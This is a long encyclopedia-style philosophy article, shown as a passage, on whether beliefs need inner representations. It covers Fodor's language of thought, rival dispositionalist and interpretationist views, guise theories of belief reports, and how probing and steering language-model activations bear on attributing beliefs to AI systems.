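# Inner Representations and the Attribution of Belief to AI Systems

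## What is a belief, and what could stand between a believer and a proposition?

A belief, in the philosopher's sense, is the state of taking something to be the case. It requires neither strong conviction nor reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives as examples that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. People now talk about software in the same way, saying, for example, that a chatbot believes the meeting is on Tuesday. Whether such remarks are ever literally true depends partly on how the software works and partly on what believing is, which philosophers disagree about. One family of theories requires something inside the believer that represents the thing believed. Rival theories focus on how the believer acts and reacts, and treat its internal workings as incidental. This old dispute has become more practical with language models, because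 engineers can read and alter every number inside one, which nobody can do with a brain.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* uses the running example "Galileo believes that the earth moves". The thing Galileo believes is a *proposition*, which is true or false whatever words express it. "La terra si muove" and "the earth moves" express the same proposition, so Galileo and a schoolchild four centuries later can believe the same thing. People can also have other attitudes to that proposition, as Cardinal Bellarmine may fear that the earth moves and someone else may hope that it does. Philosophers call all these states propositional attitudes, and they often distinguish beliefs from desires by "direction of fit". If the earth stands still, Galileo's belief is mistaken, whereas a desire that the earth move would only be unsatisfied.

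Galileo's belief is about the earth. The technical word for this aboutness is *intentionality*, which here has nothing to do with doing something on purpose. Sentences have it too, and they illustrate a distinction that matters a good deal for machines. The ink of a printed sentence is the *vehicle*, and what it represents to be the case is the *content*. The vehicle has physical properties, such as being faded or smudged, that the content lacks. One content can have many vehicles, as the Italian and English sentences show. The same marks could also have had a different content. In some other language, "the earth moves" might have meant that snow is white. If a mind contains vehicles, they are presumably states of the brain. In an artificial network they would be patterns of numbers.

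### From two places to three

Gottlob Frege and, in some of his writings, Bertrand Russell held that belief is a relation between a believer and a proposition, with nothing in between. Since people far apart in space and time can share a belief, Frege concluded that propositions belong neither to any one mind nor to the physical world. He put them in a "third realm" of abstract objects.

If propositions are abstract objects, it is hard to say how anyone comes to believe one. Philosophers generally assume that abstract objects have no causes or effects, so Galileo and the proposition that the earth moves cannot act on each other. Yet his believing it had many effects, including his trial. Frege answered that we "grasp" propositions, but he never worked out what grasping is. By 1918 Russell was writing that "obviously propositions are nothing", though according to the Internet Encyclopedia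 of Philosophy, it is doubtful that he managed to do without them.

The difficulty is real, but it does not refute the two-place view. "Galileo weighs eighty kilos" relates a man to a number, and this relation is not puzzling because facts about his body and the earth's gravity determine which number it is. The two-place view lacks a similar explanation for belief, of what about Galileo relates him to this proposition rather than another.

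One way to explain how Galileo is related to a proposition is to posit a representation in his head. Stephen Stich's chapter *Beliefs as Mental Sentences* sorts relational theories of belief by whether they relate the believer to a proposition or to a mental sentence. Jerry Fodor, the American philosopher who did most to develop the mental-sentence approach, used both. On his view, Galileo's brain contains a representation that means that the earth moves and that works in him the way beliefs work. We can call any theory of this kind a *vehicle account*, where the vehicle is the representation. The believer is linked to the vehicle by what it does inside him, and the vehicle is linked to the proposition by what it means. Neither link requires a mind to reach outside space and time, but the second replaces the puzzle of how a mind grasps a proposition with the puzzle of how a lump of brain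 tissue, or a list of numbers, can mean anything.

The *belief role* is what a representation has to do to count as a belief. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science divides this role into conditions on input, output and what happens in between. Evidence that it is raining typically produces the belief that it is raining. Together with a wish to stay dry, that belief typically leads a person to carry an umbrella, and the person treats the rain as settled in further reasoning. Philosophers sometimes say that a representation with this role is in the "belief box", without supposing that there is an actual box. The role matters because meaning alone does not make a representation a belief. Someone who supposes for the sake of argument that the earth moves has a representation with that content, but does not thereby believe it.

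Guise accounts also put a third thing between believer and proposition, and they are easy to confuse with Fodor's account. Lois Lane believes that Superman is strong and denies that Clark Kent is, though they are the same man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* uses her to introduce Frege's puzzle about substituting one name for another. Some philosophers respond that Lois believes a single proposition about this man when she thinks of him in one way, but not when she thinks of him in the other. A *guise* is such a way of thinking of a proposition, and a *guise account* treats believing from the start as a three-way relation among a believer, a proposition and a guise.

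Belief has a structure like that of being a grandmother on a vehicle account, and like that of giving on a guise account. Ann is Carl's grandmother because Ben is her child and Carl's parent. These two-place facts about parenthood, linked by Ben, together make her Carl's grandmother. Giving relates a giver, a gift and a recipient, and it can't be broken down into one fact about the giver and the gift and another about the gift and the recipient.

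Guise accounts and vehicle accounts are both *three-place accounts* in a loose sense, and one person can hold both, for instance by saying that Lois has two inner sentences with the same content and that these serve as her two guises. But a guise is a way of thinking and need not be a physical item, so a guise account could be true of a creature in which no anatomist would ever find a separate representation of anything. A vehicle account requires that there be such representations to find. Experiments on the insides of AI systems therefore bear directly on vehicle accounts and only indirectly on guise accounts.

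### The rivals, and beliefs nobody is thinking about

Eric Schwitzgebel rejects representationalism, the broad view that includes vehicle accounts, but estimates in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022) that it is probably the dominant model of belief in recent academic philosophy. He favours *dispositionalism*, on which to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as its believers characteristically do. In his example from *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), someone who believes there is beer in the fridge tends to go there when she wants one, and to feel surprise if she finds none. Some dispositionalists leave out the feelings. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) calls their version narrow and the version that includes feelings wide, and the difference could determine whether a machine that acts but feels nothing has beliefs. *Interpretationism*, the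 view of Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, holds that a system has whatever beliefs we would attribute to it on the best rational interpretation of its behaviour. Dennett accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would then have beliefs, such as the belief that its opponent won't give up a rook for a pawn. On both dispositionalism and interpretationism, a system's inner workings matter only so far as they produce the right pattern of dispositions or behaviour.

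Every account of belief needs to allow for beliefs that nobody is currently thinking about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief gives the example of Harry, who finds plaid ties hideous. He rarely thinks about them, and he still believes they are hideous while he sleeps. This is a *standing* belief. It becomes *occurrent* when he sees a plaid tie and the judgment comes to mind. On vehicle accounts, Harry keeps a representation in memory, and the belief is occurrent while he is using that representation. Strict dispositionalists may have to say that no belief is ever occurrent, because they treat the passing thought as only a manifestation of the belief, as running one lap is a manifestation of being a fast runner.

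### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, made up of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number called its *weight*. A unit multiplies each input by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the total, and passes the output to the next *layer* of units. The network processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.

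Suppose someone types "New Orleans is in", the example Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein use in their introduction to the subject (Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers. At every layer two things happen to these lists. A mechanism called attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the list for "Orleans" comes to reflect the "New" before it, and then a small network reworks each list separately. From the final list for the final token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

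P(next token | all the tokens so far)

A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability here and "banana" a very low one. The program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. A chatbot produces all its text this way, one token at a time.

The weights come from training. In the first phase, the model predicts what comes next in enormous amounts of text, and after each prediction an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make the real continuation more probable. Further training uses sample conversations and human rankings of answers to turn the model into an assistant. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. *Activations* are the numbers the network computes from the weights while it processes a particular text, including the lists just described, and they change with every input. One might compare weights to standing beliefs and activations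 to occurrent ones. The comparison is a useful starting point, but it assumes that the weights hold something like Harry's stored opinion of ties, which needs to be shown.

Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the common argument that a model cannot believe anything because it only predicts tokens (Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*). The argument confuses the target that shaped a system with a description of what the system does to reach it. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that evolution selected humans for passing on genes, yet humans track the truth about quite a few things. This doesn't show that language models have beliefs, but it does mean that someone has to examine the models to find out.

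Researchers rely largely on two tools to examine a network's internal representations. The first is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read some property off the network's activations. Millière and Buckner give an example from grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should continue with "are", although the nearest noun is singular. To find out whether the activations encode that the subject is plural, researchers run many sentences through the model, record the activations at one layer, train a probe to sort the singular cases from the plural ones, and test it on new sentences. The probe receives only the activations, which Herrmann and Levinstein compare to judging from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim.

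The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a coefficient, adds up the products and checks whether the total passes a threshold. Geometrically, the coefficients define a direction. Imagine that a model had just two activations, so that each statement it processed could be plotted as a dot on a sheet of paper. If the true statements gathered towards one side and the false ones towards the other, an arrow from the false side to the true side would be a *truth direction*. Real models have thousands of dimensions and the two groups rarely separate so cleanly, but the same idea applies.

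A successful probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. *Steering* tests for use. Researchers replace the activations h with h + αv, where v is the chosen direction and α sets the size of the change, and then observe the output. If a change from plural towards singular makes the model write "is" instead of "are", the model was relying on that feature of its activations. Researchers can also test for use by erasing information. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which removing information about grammatical number damaged a model's ability to match verbs to subjects.

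### One question becomes four

Suppose someone asks whether a chatbot believes that New Orleans is in Louisiana. A dispositionalist would look at how it answers and acts across a wide range of situations. On the vehicle account, the question divides into four separate questions, and a system could pass some and fail others.

A belief needs a vehicle, meaning a state inside the system that could carry the proposition's content, whether a pattern of activations or something in the weights. Probes can suggest candidates, but a model might produce the right answer without any single state that corresponds to it.

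An internal state can correlate with the fact that New Orleans is in Louisiana, and even steer the system's output, without representing that fact. Millière and Buckner stress that a representation must be able to be wrong, and neither a probe nor an intervention can by itself establish what would make the state right or wrong. That requires a theory of content, and the competing theories disagree about what determines a state's content.

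To count as a belief, a state has to respond to evidence, feed into inference and guide what the system does when it is not pretending. A model writing a novel in which New Orleans is in Texas may well represent the city as being there, but that representation is not a belief, any more than a human novelist's would be.

*Whose belief is it?* This question rarely arises for people, since each brain belongs to one believer. But a company can run a single set of weights in thousands of conversations at once, each with its own activations and sometimes its own assigned character. It can also place the model inside a *language agent*, a program that runs a language model in a loop with written memory, plans and tools. The sentence about New Orleans might then be stored in a text file that the model reads when needed. The believer could be the weights, one running conversation, the character or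 the whole program, and finding the vehicle does not settle which.

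## Why think that believing requires an inner representation?

The four questions about New Orleans arise only for someone who accepts the vehicle account. Fodor gave its standard formulation in his 1987 book *Psychosemantics*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. In slightly simpler words:

> O has attitude A to P if and only if O bears R to M.

O is any organism, P is a proposition, and M is a mental representation that means that P. R is a "computational" relation, which we can define by how the organism produces and uses M. If Galileo believes that the earth moves and Bellarmine fears that it does, each has a representation with that meaning, but Galileo's relation to his differs from Bellarmine's. Read strictly, Fodor's wording would allow R to vary from one believer to the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* rules this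 out by assigning exactly one relation to each attitude.

Hartry Field had divided belief along the same line in 1978. He wrote "believes\*", with a star, for the relation between a person and an inner sentence:

> X believes that P if and only if, for some inner sentence S, X believes\* S and S means that P.

Galileo believes that the earth moves, but he believes\* a string of symbols in his head. This distinction is useful because people can study his relation to the symbols separately from what the symbols mean. A neuroscientist might discover that some pattern of firing responds to evidence and guides action without knowing what the pattern means. A vehicle account also doesn't commit anyone to Frege's third realm, since Field declined to posit propositions, while Fodor kept them.

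Some philosophers, such as Speaks (2003) in *Three Views of Language & the Mind*, deny that we can explain belief by first giving meanings to inner representations. Speaks instead explains people's beliefs in terms of what they perceive, how they are disposed to act, and what the sentences of their public language mean.

In *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, Stich describes the claim that beliefs are relations to inner sentences as a hypothesis about what beliefs turn out to be, which its defenders support with whatever evidence helps. They do not usually claim that this is what the word "belief" means. Their arguments are therefore mostly inferences to the best explanation. The strength of such an argument depends on how much worse the rival explanations are, and the best explanation of human beings may not apply to everything that believes.

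### The belief box

Stich imagines finding a tiny screen in his head covered with English sentences. If the text turned out to be Gibbon's *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*, nobody would take the sentences for his beliefs. The sentences might instead match what he believes, with "there is an elephant in front of me" appearing when an elephant comes into view and vanishing when it leaves. This match still isn't enough to make them his beliefs, because a surgeon might remove the screen and find that Stich thinks and acts exactly as before, in which case the screen was only a record of his beliefs.

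Suppose there is also a device that reads "All Italians love pasta" and "Sven is an Italian" and writes "Sven loves pasta". If hiding the sentence about Sven's nationality prevents the device from writing the new one, and if the sentences guide action in a similar way, Stich thinks we could safely call them the objects of the person's beliefs. Researchers run much the same test on a neural network when they erase information from its activations and check whether its output changes.

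The sentences on this last screen are in Stich's "belief box", an image that comes from Stephen Schiffer. To say that a representation is in someone's belief box is to say that she believes\* it. The contents of the box could be scattered across the brain, they need not be in English, and nobody inside has to read them. But the image does imply that all beliefs share one role, and that the representations in the box can also play other roles. Rey (1998), in *Language of thought*, lists the "promiscuity" of the attitudes among the facts that inner sentences explain. Someone can also hope or fear whatever she can believe. On the box picture, the same sentence is then in a different box.

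The image explains nothing until someone specifies the role, and Fodor left the details to scientific psychology. That is reasonable for human belief, since psychologists can study people whom everyone agrees to be believers. It is less helpful for a machine that has only some parts of the human role, because there is no agreement on which parts a believer can do without.

### Causes that can be true or false

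According to Fodor, beliefs have three essential properties. They can be true or false, they cause things, and the generalisations of commonsense psychology are largely correct about them. The first two are an odd combination, since a falling rock has effects without being true or false, and a proposition has a truth value but no effects. A written sentence has both properties, because its marks can trigger a scanner and also express something true. If beliefs involve inner sentences, they can have both properties in the same way.

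One difficulty is that if the physical shape of an inner sentence does all the causing, its meaning may make no difference to what happens. Stich drew the radical conclusion that cognitive psychology worked with inner syntax and should not appeal to contentful states at all. Other philosophers hold that meaning does influence computation. They compare it to the momentum of a baseball, which helps break a window even though the window does not represent momentum, so a property can have effects without anything representing it. But the ball has its momentum at the moment of impact, whereas the meaning of a brain state may depend on things far away or long ago, so it remains unclear whether meaning can have effects in the same way.

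Even if that problem has a solution, a dispositionalist can agree that something inside Galileo causes his behaviour and still deny that any part of it means that the earth moves. A rubber band stretches because of its molecular structure, yet no piece of the rubber corresponds to the fact that it would stretch if someone pulled it gently. Galileo's brain might produce the whole pattern of believing in a similar way.

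The vehicle theorist can answer that one belief can cause an action without another doing so. A woman may believe that a café is cheap and that her brother works there, but go in only because she believes it is cheap. If that is a fact about what moved her, the two beliefs must be distinct states inside her that can cause actions separately. Fodor's slogan was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation", and he restricted his schema to beliefs at work in someone's thinking, so tacit beliefs need a separate account.

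This argument is the best candidate for one that applies to every possible believer, because it doesn't depend on peculiarities of human psychology. If beliefs are by nature separate causes, then anything that has beliefs, whether it is made of neurons or silicon, needs separate inner states to do the causing. The weak point is the premise that beliefs are separate causes. Someone who thinks that "she went in because her brother works there" makes sense of her action without picking out one event in her head has no reason to accept that premise.

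### How a machine can follow logic

The *language of thought hypothesis* adds to the vehicle account the claim that inner representations have parts, as sentences have words, and that the meaning of the whole depends on what the parts mean and how they are arranged. Philosophers call this inner language Mentalese, and a creature could have it without speaking any language. Most defenders of the hypothesis think Mentalese contains counterparts of "not", "or" and "if".

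Structure of this kind makes it possible for a mechanism to reason without understanding anything. Take modus ponens, the inference from "if R then W" and "R" to "W". Let R mean that it is raining and W that the street is wet, and suppose that a system's belief box holds two strings, IF(R, W) and R. The system then goes through these steps:

1. It finds a string that begins with IF.
2. It copies whatever stands in the first slot, here R.
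3. It compares the copy, mark by mark, with the other strings in the box, and finds a match.
4. It copies whatever stands in the second slot, here W, and adds it to the box.

The system now believes\* W, and so believes that the street is wet. It never consulted what R or W means, and it would have done the same with strings about pasta. This causal process still preserves truth. "If R then W" is false when R is true and W is false, so whenever both starting strings are true, W must be true as well. The system need not store the rule as another sentence, because the rule can be built into how it operates. Fodor, in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology*, made it a general condition on mental processes that they have access only to the formal properties of representations.

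Some evidence suggests that people reason this way without trying to. "All birds fly; penguins are birds; so penguins fly" is a valid argument with a false conclusion. Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, review experiments in which people were on average slower to identify a conclusion as false when it followed validly from the premises than when it did not. The effect persisted when experimenters gave people a second task that loaded their memory, and when experimenters told them to consider only whether the conclusion was believable. Something in these people apparently registered logical form even though the task didn't require it.

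But people often make logical mistakes, and some critics argue that they make more than a mind running on rules like the one above would. The worked example shows one way a physical thing can respect logic, but not whether there are others. As an argument about humans, it has some experimental support, but it gives no reason to think that a believer that reasoned badly, or by some other mechanism, would need inner sentences.

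### Related thoughts and split attitudes

Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Philosophers call this feature of thought *systematicity*. A tourist with a phrasebook might be able to say only one of these things, but thought does not seem to work that way. The language of thought hypothesis explains why. If a thinker builds the first thought out of separate symbols for John, Mary and loving, she already has everything she needs to build the second.

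In 1988, Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that the mere fact that a mind is a neural network doesn't explain why all the minds we find are systematic. They didn't deny that a network could be systematic, but they objected that one could just as easily build a network that represents John's loving Mary and cannot represent Mary's loving John. If a network is systematic because it manipulates structured symbols, it is simply the hardware on which a language of thought runs.

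Several replies explain systematicity in other ways. Terence Horgan and John Tienson pointed out that animals survive by tracking objects whose properties and relations keep changing, which would favour systematic minds however they are built. Andy Clark traced systematicity to the way people ascribe thoughts. On a view like his, we would hesitate to credit someone with the thought that John loves Mary if she could not understand the thought that Mary loves John, so systematicity would come partly from our standards for ascribing thoughts.

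Even if all these replies fail, the argument concerns only the minds we happen to know. Fodor called systematicity "a contingent feature of thought", and *The best game in town* (Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, 2023) repeats the phrase with approval. If thought could exist without systematicity, we can't learn what all thinkers must have by explaining systematicity. The evidence for systematicity is also narrow. As Porot and Mandelbaum note, it comes largely from introspection and from the sentences people can produce and understand, neither of which helps with infants or animals.

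A related argument, from *productivity*, starts from our apparent ability to think an unlimited number of new thoughts. Someone who can think about John's daughter can think about John's daughter's daughter, and so on. A finite stock of symbols with rules for combining them would explain this ability. But no one has ever had infinitely many thoughts, so a sceptic can dismiss the unlimited ability as an idealisation.

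Lois Lane supplies a different kind of evidence, because she thinks that Superman is strong and Clark Kent is not, although they are the same man. According to Rescorla (2023), in *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Fodor later proposed that words of Mentalese serve as the different ways of thinking of a thing. On this proposal, Lois has two inner names for one man and puts "is strong" after only one of them. This also explains why she would call for Superman in an emergency but not for Clark. However, a dispositionalist can describe the same facts without inner names by saying that the cape triggers one group of her dispositions and the glasses trigger another. The case shows that we need something finer-grained than the man and his strength to describe Lois, but a guise, or way of thinking of him, would be enough.

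Fodor's broadest argument starts from how well commonsense psychology works. One of his generalisations is that if someone wants P, believes that P won't happen unless Q, and believes that she can bring about Q, then other things being equal she tries to bring about Q. In his example, John wants rain and believes that it won't rain unless he washes his car, so we can predict that he will wash it. The generalisation has exceptions, such as when John is afraid of the neighbour's dog, but so do those of every science except basic physics. Since the predictions are usually right, Fodor concluded that the attributions behind them are often true and describe real causes inside people.

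Most of his opponents would accept everything up to the last step. Interpretationists think that attributions of belief are true because they predict behavior so well. Prediction can also succeed without a matching representation, as when a programmer says that a chess program thinks it should bring its queen out early, although no line of the program means anything like that. The success of commonsense psychology is good evidence that people have beliefs, but inferring vehicles from it requires the further premise that beliefs are separate causes, and the inference then rests entirely on that premise.

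### Maps, images and vectors

An inner representation could be something like a map instead of a sentence. David Armstrong, and later David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, proposed that we believe by means of such representations. A map has parts that contribute to the meaning of the whole, it can be wrong, and a traveller can steer by it. It can also supply some related beliefs together, without a separate representation for each. For example, an inner map that puts the church north of the river also puts the river south of the church.

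Logically complex beliefs are hard to express in maps or pictures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who thinks that if Plácido Domingo isn't singing, the concert will either be conducted by Gustavo Dudamel or be cancelled. It is hard to imagine a map that represents this belief. Negating a map doesn't produce another map, and neither does joining two maps with "or". A picture of a park without a rabbit comes close to "there is no rabbit in the park", but it also depicts trees and benches, and nothing in it singles out the rabbit's absence. Pictures also don't divide into parts the way sentences do. Deleting "red" from "a red dog" leaves "a dog", but in a painting the patch that shows the colour also shows the animal.

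A believer with only maps could therefore have a great many beliefs about where things are, but few or none that involve "if", "or" or "not", so the modus ponens machine would have nothing to work on. Fodor and many cognitive scientists accept that human minds use several formats. This qualifies the language of thought hypothesis but doesn't weaken the vehicle account.

Vectors, meaning lists of numbers, are the format that matters most for neural networks, since activations are vectors. They can have structure without having parts in the ordinary sense, as a toy code shows. Let John be 5 and Mary be 3. Let the role of lover be the pair (0.6, 0.8) and the role of beloved the pair (0.8, −0.6). To code a thought, multiply each person's number by the pair for his or her role and add the results:

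John loves Mary: 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 3 × (0.8, −0.6) = (5.4, 2.2)

Mary loves John: 3 × (0.6, 0.8) + 5 × (0.8, −0.6) = (5.8, −0.6)

Neither 5.4 nor 2.2 stands for John, but John can be recovered from the pair. To find out who does the loving in (5.4, 2.2), we multiply its entries by those of the lover pair and add the results, which gives John's number: 5.4 × 0.6 + 2.2 × 0.8 = 5. Paul Smolensky's "tensor product" scheme works on this principle, with longer lists of numbers for both the people and the roles.

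Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that a genuine constituent has to be present whenever the whole is, as the word "John" is present in "John loves Mary". Quilty-Dunn and colleagues similarly think that tensor products don't preserve the identity of the original elements. David Chalmers and others replied that a network can operate on such codes in ways that respect their structure, without first unpacking them. Murat Aydede went further and suggested that this is just another physical form that Mentalese could take. The disagreement affects whether such a network has a *language* of thought, but it makes little difference to whether the network has vehicles, because (5.4, 2.2) is a physical state that could carry a content whichever side is right. Finding nothing that resembles a sentence inside a language model would therefore not refute the vehicle account.

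### The best game in town?

Early defenders of the language of thought said it was the only serious explanation available. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues claim only that it is the best one, based on experiments. They look for six properties in mental representations: separable parts, roles that stay the same whatever fills them, predicates that apply to subjects, logical operators, use in automatic inference, and abstract content. Perhaps none is strictly necessary, but Quilty-Dunn and colleagues predict that the six tend to occur together, in vision and in animals as well as in adult reasoning.

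One of their examples is a study by Benedek Kurdi and Yarrow Dunham on snap judgments of people, which psychologists have often explained as mere association. Participants read that if they saw a green circle, they could conclude that someone called Ibbonif was trustworthy, and if they saw a purple pentagon, that he was malicious. They then saw one of the shapes. If only association were at work, their attitudes to Ibbonif should have been neutral, since his name had appeared with one good word and one bad. Instead, their attitudes followed the shape they saw, even on a test designed to measure attitudes they weren't deliberately expressing. People who read a conditional sentence but saw no shape formed no such attitude.

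This is good evidence against pure association in humans, but weaker evidence for an inner language distinct from English, because the participants were adults who had just read English sentences.

A task with hidden rewards avoids that problem. Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey hid one sticker in one of two cups and a second sticker in one of another two, then showed the child that one of the cups was empty. A child who reasons "A or B; not A; so B" will choose the empty cup's partner, which must hold a sticker. Each cup in the other pair has only an even chance of holding one. Three-year-olds and five-year-olds succeeded. Children of two and a half did not, although children that age pass a simpler version with two cups. Griffin, an African grey parrot, chose correctly on nearly every trial of a modified version in which guessing would succeed about a third of the time.

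Quilty-Dunn and colleagues take such results to suggest that some animals have inner counterparts of "or" and "not". They attribute the younger children's failure to the difficulty of tracking so many cups or of using negation. Explaining failures this way risks making the hypothesis hard to refute, but they also offer independent support. In another task, twelve-month-olds' eyes moved and their pupils widened in the same way as those of adults who were reasoning by elimination. Carey herself doubts that the data show so much logic. Porot and Mandelbaum, who favour the logical reading, acknowledge that researchers still disagree about whether the subjects reason logically or simulate the possibilities one at a time.

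The paper drew some thirty published commentaries. Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, argued that separable parts, fixed roles and logical operators all fit actual human cognition poorly, and that the hypothesis describes how people ought to think. In a milder reply he co-wrote, the psychologist Joshua Hartshorne accepted language-like representations as part of the best theory but held that nobody can understand them in isolation from the other parts. On balance, the experiments make it likely that human minds, and perhaps some animal minds, contain structured representations, but they leave open how much of human belief depends on these representations.

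### Only humans, or every believer?

An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* calls the view an empirical thesis about thought. But Fodor's schema applies to "any organism", and it is unclear whether evidence about people, children and a parrot can support a claim that broad.

Evidence about what human beliefs consist of may or may not generalise to all beliefs. Chemists examined samples of water and found H₂O, and most philosophers now hold that nothing else could be water, however similar it looked and tasted. But birds fly by flapping their wings, and no one infers that aeroplanes don't fly. If belief is like water, discovering what human beliefs consist of tells us what any belief must be, whereas if it is like flight, we learn only how one kind of creature believes.

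People attributed beliefs to one another for thousands of years while knowing nothing about brains, which suggests that believing doesn't require an inner representation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that most of us would be strongly inclined to accept an alien as a believer if it fitted smoothly into human society, whatever it was made of. This inclination doesn't settle the question. Fodor could accept the alien too, since its odd chemistry might still implement the right representations. His schema excludes only a being that behaved like a believer but had no such representations, and people's intuitions about that case are much less firm.

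Fodor's aims support requiring an inner representation. He wanted to identify states that resemble ordinary beliefs closely enough and also obey scientific laws, rather than to capture every ordinary use of "believes". Someone with that aim may restrict the term "belief" to states that involve inner representations, as chemists restrict "water" to H2O. A system could then lack beliefs in Fodor's sense but still have them in the everyday sense.

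The two halves of Fodor's "if and only if" therefore have different consequences for AI. Suppose researchers found a state in a language model that meant that New Orleans is in Louisiana and played the belief role. The "if" half, extended from organisms to machines, would be enough to conclude that the model believes this. If they searched thoroughly and found nothing of the kind, they would need the "only if" half to conclude that the model believes nothing about New Orleans, and the evidence from human psychology does not establish that half.

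## Does the word "believes" report a three-place relation?

Some philosophers look for the structure of belief in the grammar of sentences such as "Galileo believes that the earth moves". At first sight, the grammar suggests only two places. If the sentence is true, there is something Galileo believes. If Sara also believes that the earth moves, there is something they both believe. And if Sara believes everything Galileo says, and he says that the earth moves, then she believes that too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that logicians can capture all these inferences by giving the report the form B(g, p), a relation between Galileo and a proposition named by "that the earth moves". Lois Lane's beliefs about Superman pose a problem for this analysis.

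### One man, two names

Consider two reports about Lois from before she learns Superman's secret:

> (1) Lois believes that Superman is strong.
>
> (2) Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong.

Most people would call (1) true and (2) false, though (2) differs only in using another name for the same man. Philosophers call this *substitution failure*. Outside belief reports, swapping the names does not change whether a sentence is true, since if Superman is strong, so is Clark Kent.

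The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two plausible principles about belief. Under the first, which Saul Kripke named disquotation, someone who sincerely and reflectively accepts a sentence she understands believes what it expresses. Under its converse, someone who sincerely and reflectively refuses to accept a sentence doesn't believe what it expresses. Lois accepts "Superman is strong" and refuses to accept "Clark Kent is strong". If both sentences express the same proposition, the two principles imply that she both believes it and doesn't believe it. We would then be contradicting ourselves in describing her beliefs, even though she hasn't contradicted herself.

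Frege avoided this by denying that there is only one proposition. On his view a name has a *sense*, a way of presenting its bearer, and after "believes" the name refers to its sense instead of its bearer. Belief remains a two-place relation, and the ways of thinking are part of the proposition. But suppose a physicist called Bob Smith says "Alice believes that I will solve an important problem". His "I" doesn't indicate how Alice thinks of him, and she certainly doesn't think of him as "I". People may also share a belief about Smith while thinking of him in different ways. Fregeans can reply that the believer's way of thinking need only be similar enough to the speaker's, but it is hard to say how similar that is.

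Guise theorists take the ways of thinking back out of the proposition. For them, "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is strong" both express a *singular proposition*, which has the man himself as a part:

> p = ⟨Superman, being strong⟩ = ⟨Clark Kent, being strong⟩

What differs is how Lois takes p. Guise theorists disagree about whether a report such as (1) says anything about that.

### Three analyses of one report

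Salmon (1995), in *Being of Two Minds*, starts from a relation he writes as BEL. It holds among a believer, a proposition and a way of taking the proposition when the believer is disposed to assent inwardly to the proposition, taken in that way. He adds "or something along those lines", so he doesn't offer this as a finished definition. His analysis of (1) is:

> ∃x [Lois takes p in way x ∧ BEL(Lois, p, x)]

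The formula means that Lois assents to p under at least one way of taking it. The formula doesn't specify which way, so the verb "believes" relates Lois only to p. Salmon complains that many commentators miss that belief is a two-place relation on his analysis, even though BEL has three places.

The analysis of (2) is exactly the same, so (2) is true as well. Salmon accepts this, and adds a notion of *withholding* belief to describe what is odd about Lois:

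> ∃x [Lois takes p in way x ∧ ¬BEL(Lois, p, x)]

If the negation sign stood in front of "∃x", the formula would mean that there is no way of taking p in which Lois assents to it. Because the sign comes after "∃x", the formula means only that there is some way of taking p in which she doesn't assent to it. She can therefore believe p and withhold belief from it at the same time. This doesn't make her irrational, because the rule of rationality that Salmon adopts forbids only assenting to a proposition taken in one way and to its denial taken in the corresponding way.

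Salmon still has to explain why (2) sounds false. He says it is true but misleading, much like remarking that John is sober today when John never drinks. Someone who utters (2) suggests that Lois would accept the words "Clark Kent is strong", which she wouldn't. The weakness of this explanation is that people usually know when they are hinting at something, but those who reject (2) think that what it states is false. David Braun, who agrees with Salmon that (2) is true, doubts that ordinary speakers are sophisticated enough to convey information about *how* someone believes a thing.

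Stephen Schiffer proposed a theory on which the guise contributes to what the report means. Mărășoiu, in *Does the Hidden Indexical Theory of Belief Reports Have a Logical Form Problem?*, sets out a version of it, which for (1) gives:

> ∃m [Φ(m) ∧ Believes(Lois, p, m)]

Here m is a guise, or "mode of presentation", and Φ is a type of guise that the conversation makes salient. The name "Superman" normally makes Φ a type that involves the cape and the flying, and "Clark Kent" makes it a type that involves the glasses and the newspaper office. So (1) is true and (2) is false, although the proposition is the same. Philosophers call this the *hidden-indexical theory* because Φ varies with context, as the reference of "here" does, but no word in the sentence stands for it.

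Crimmins and Perry (1989), in *The Prince and the Phone Booth*, say more about what the third item is. They hold that people have *notions*, which are concrete things in the mind that stand for things in the world. Notions are as private as headaches, so two people can have similar notions but never the same one. Lois has one notion that she formed on seeing a man fly and another that she formed on meeting a colleague. Their analysis of (1) is:

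> ∃b [B(Lois, b, t) ∧ Content(b, t) = p ∧ Responsible(n, r, b)]

This means that Lois has a belief b at time t, that the content of b is p, and that her Superman notion n puts the man into role r in that content, the role of the one who is strong. Unlike Schiffer's m, n is a particular item that the speaker is talking about.

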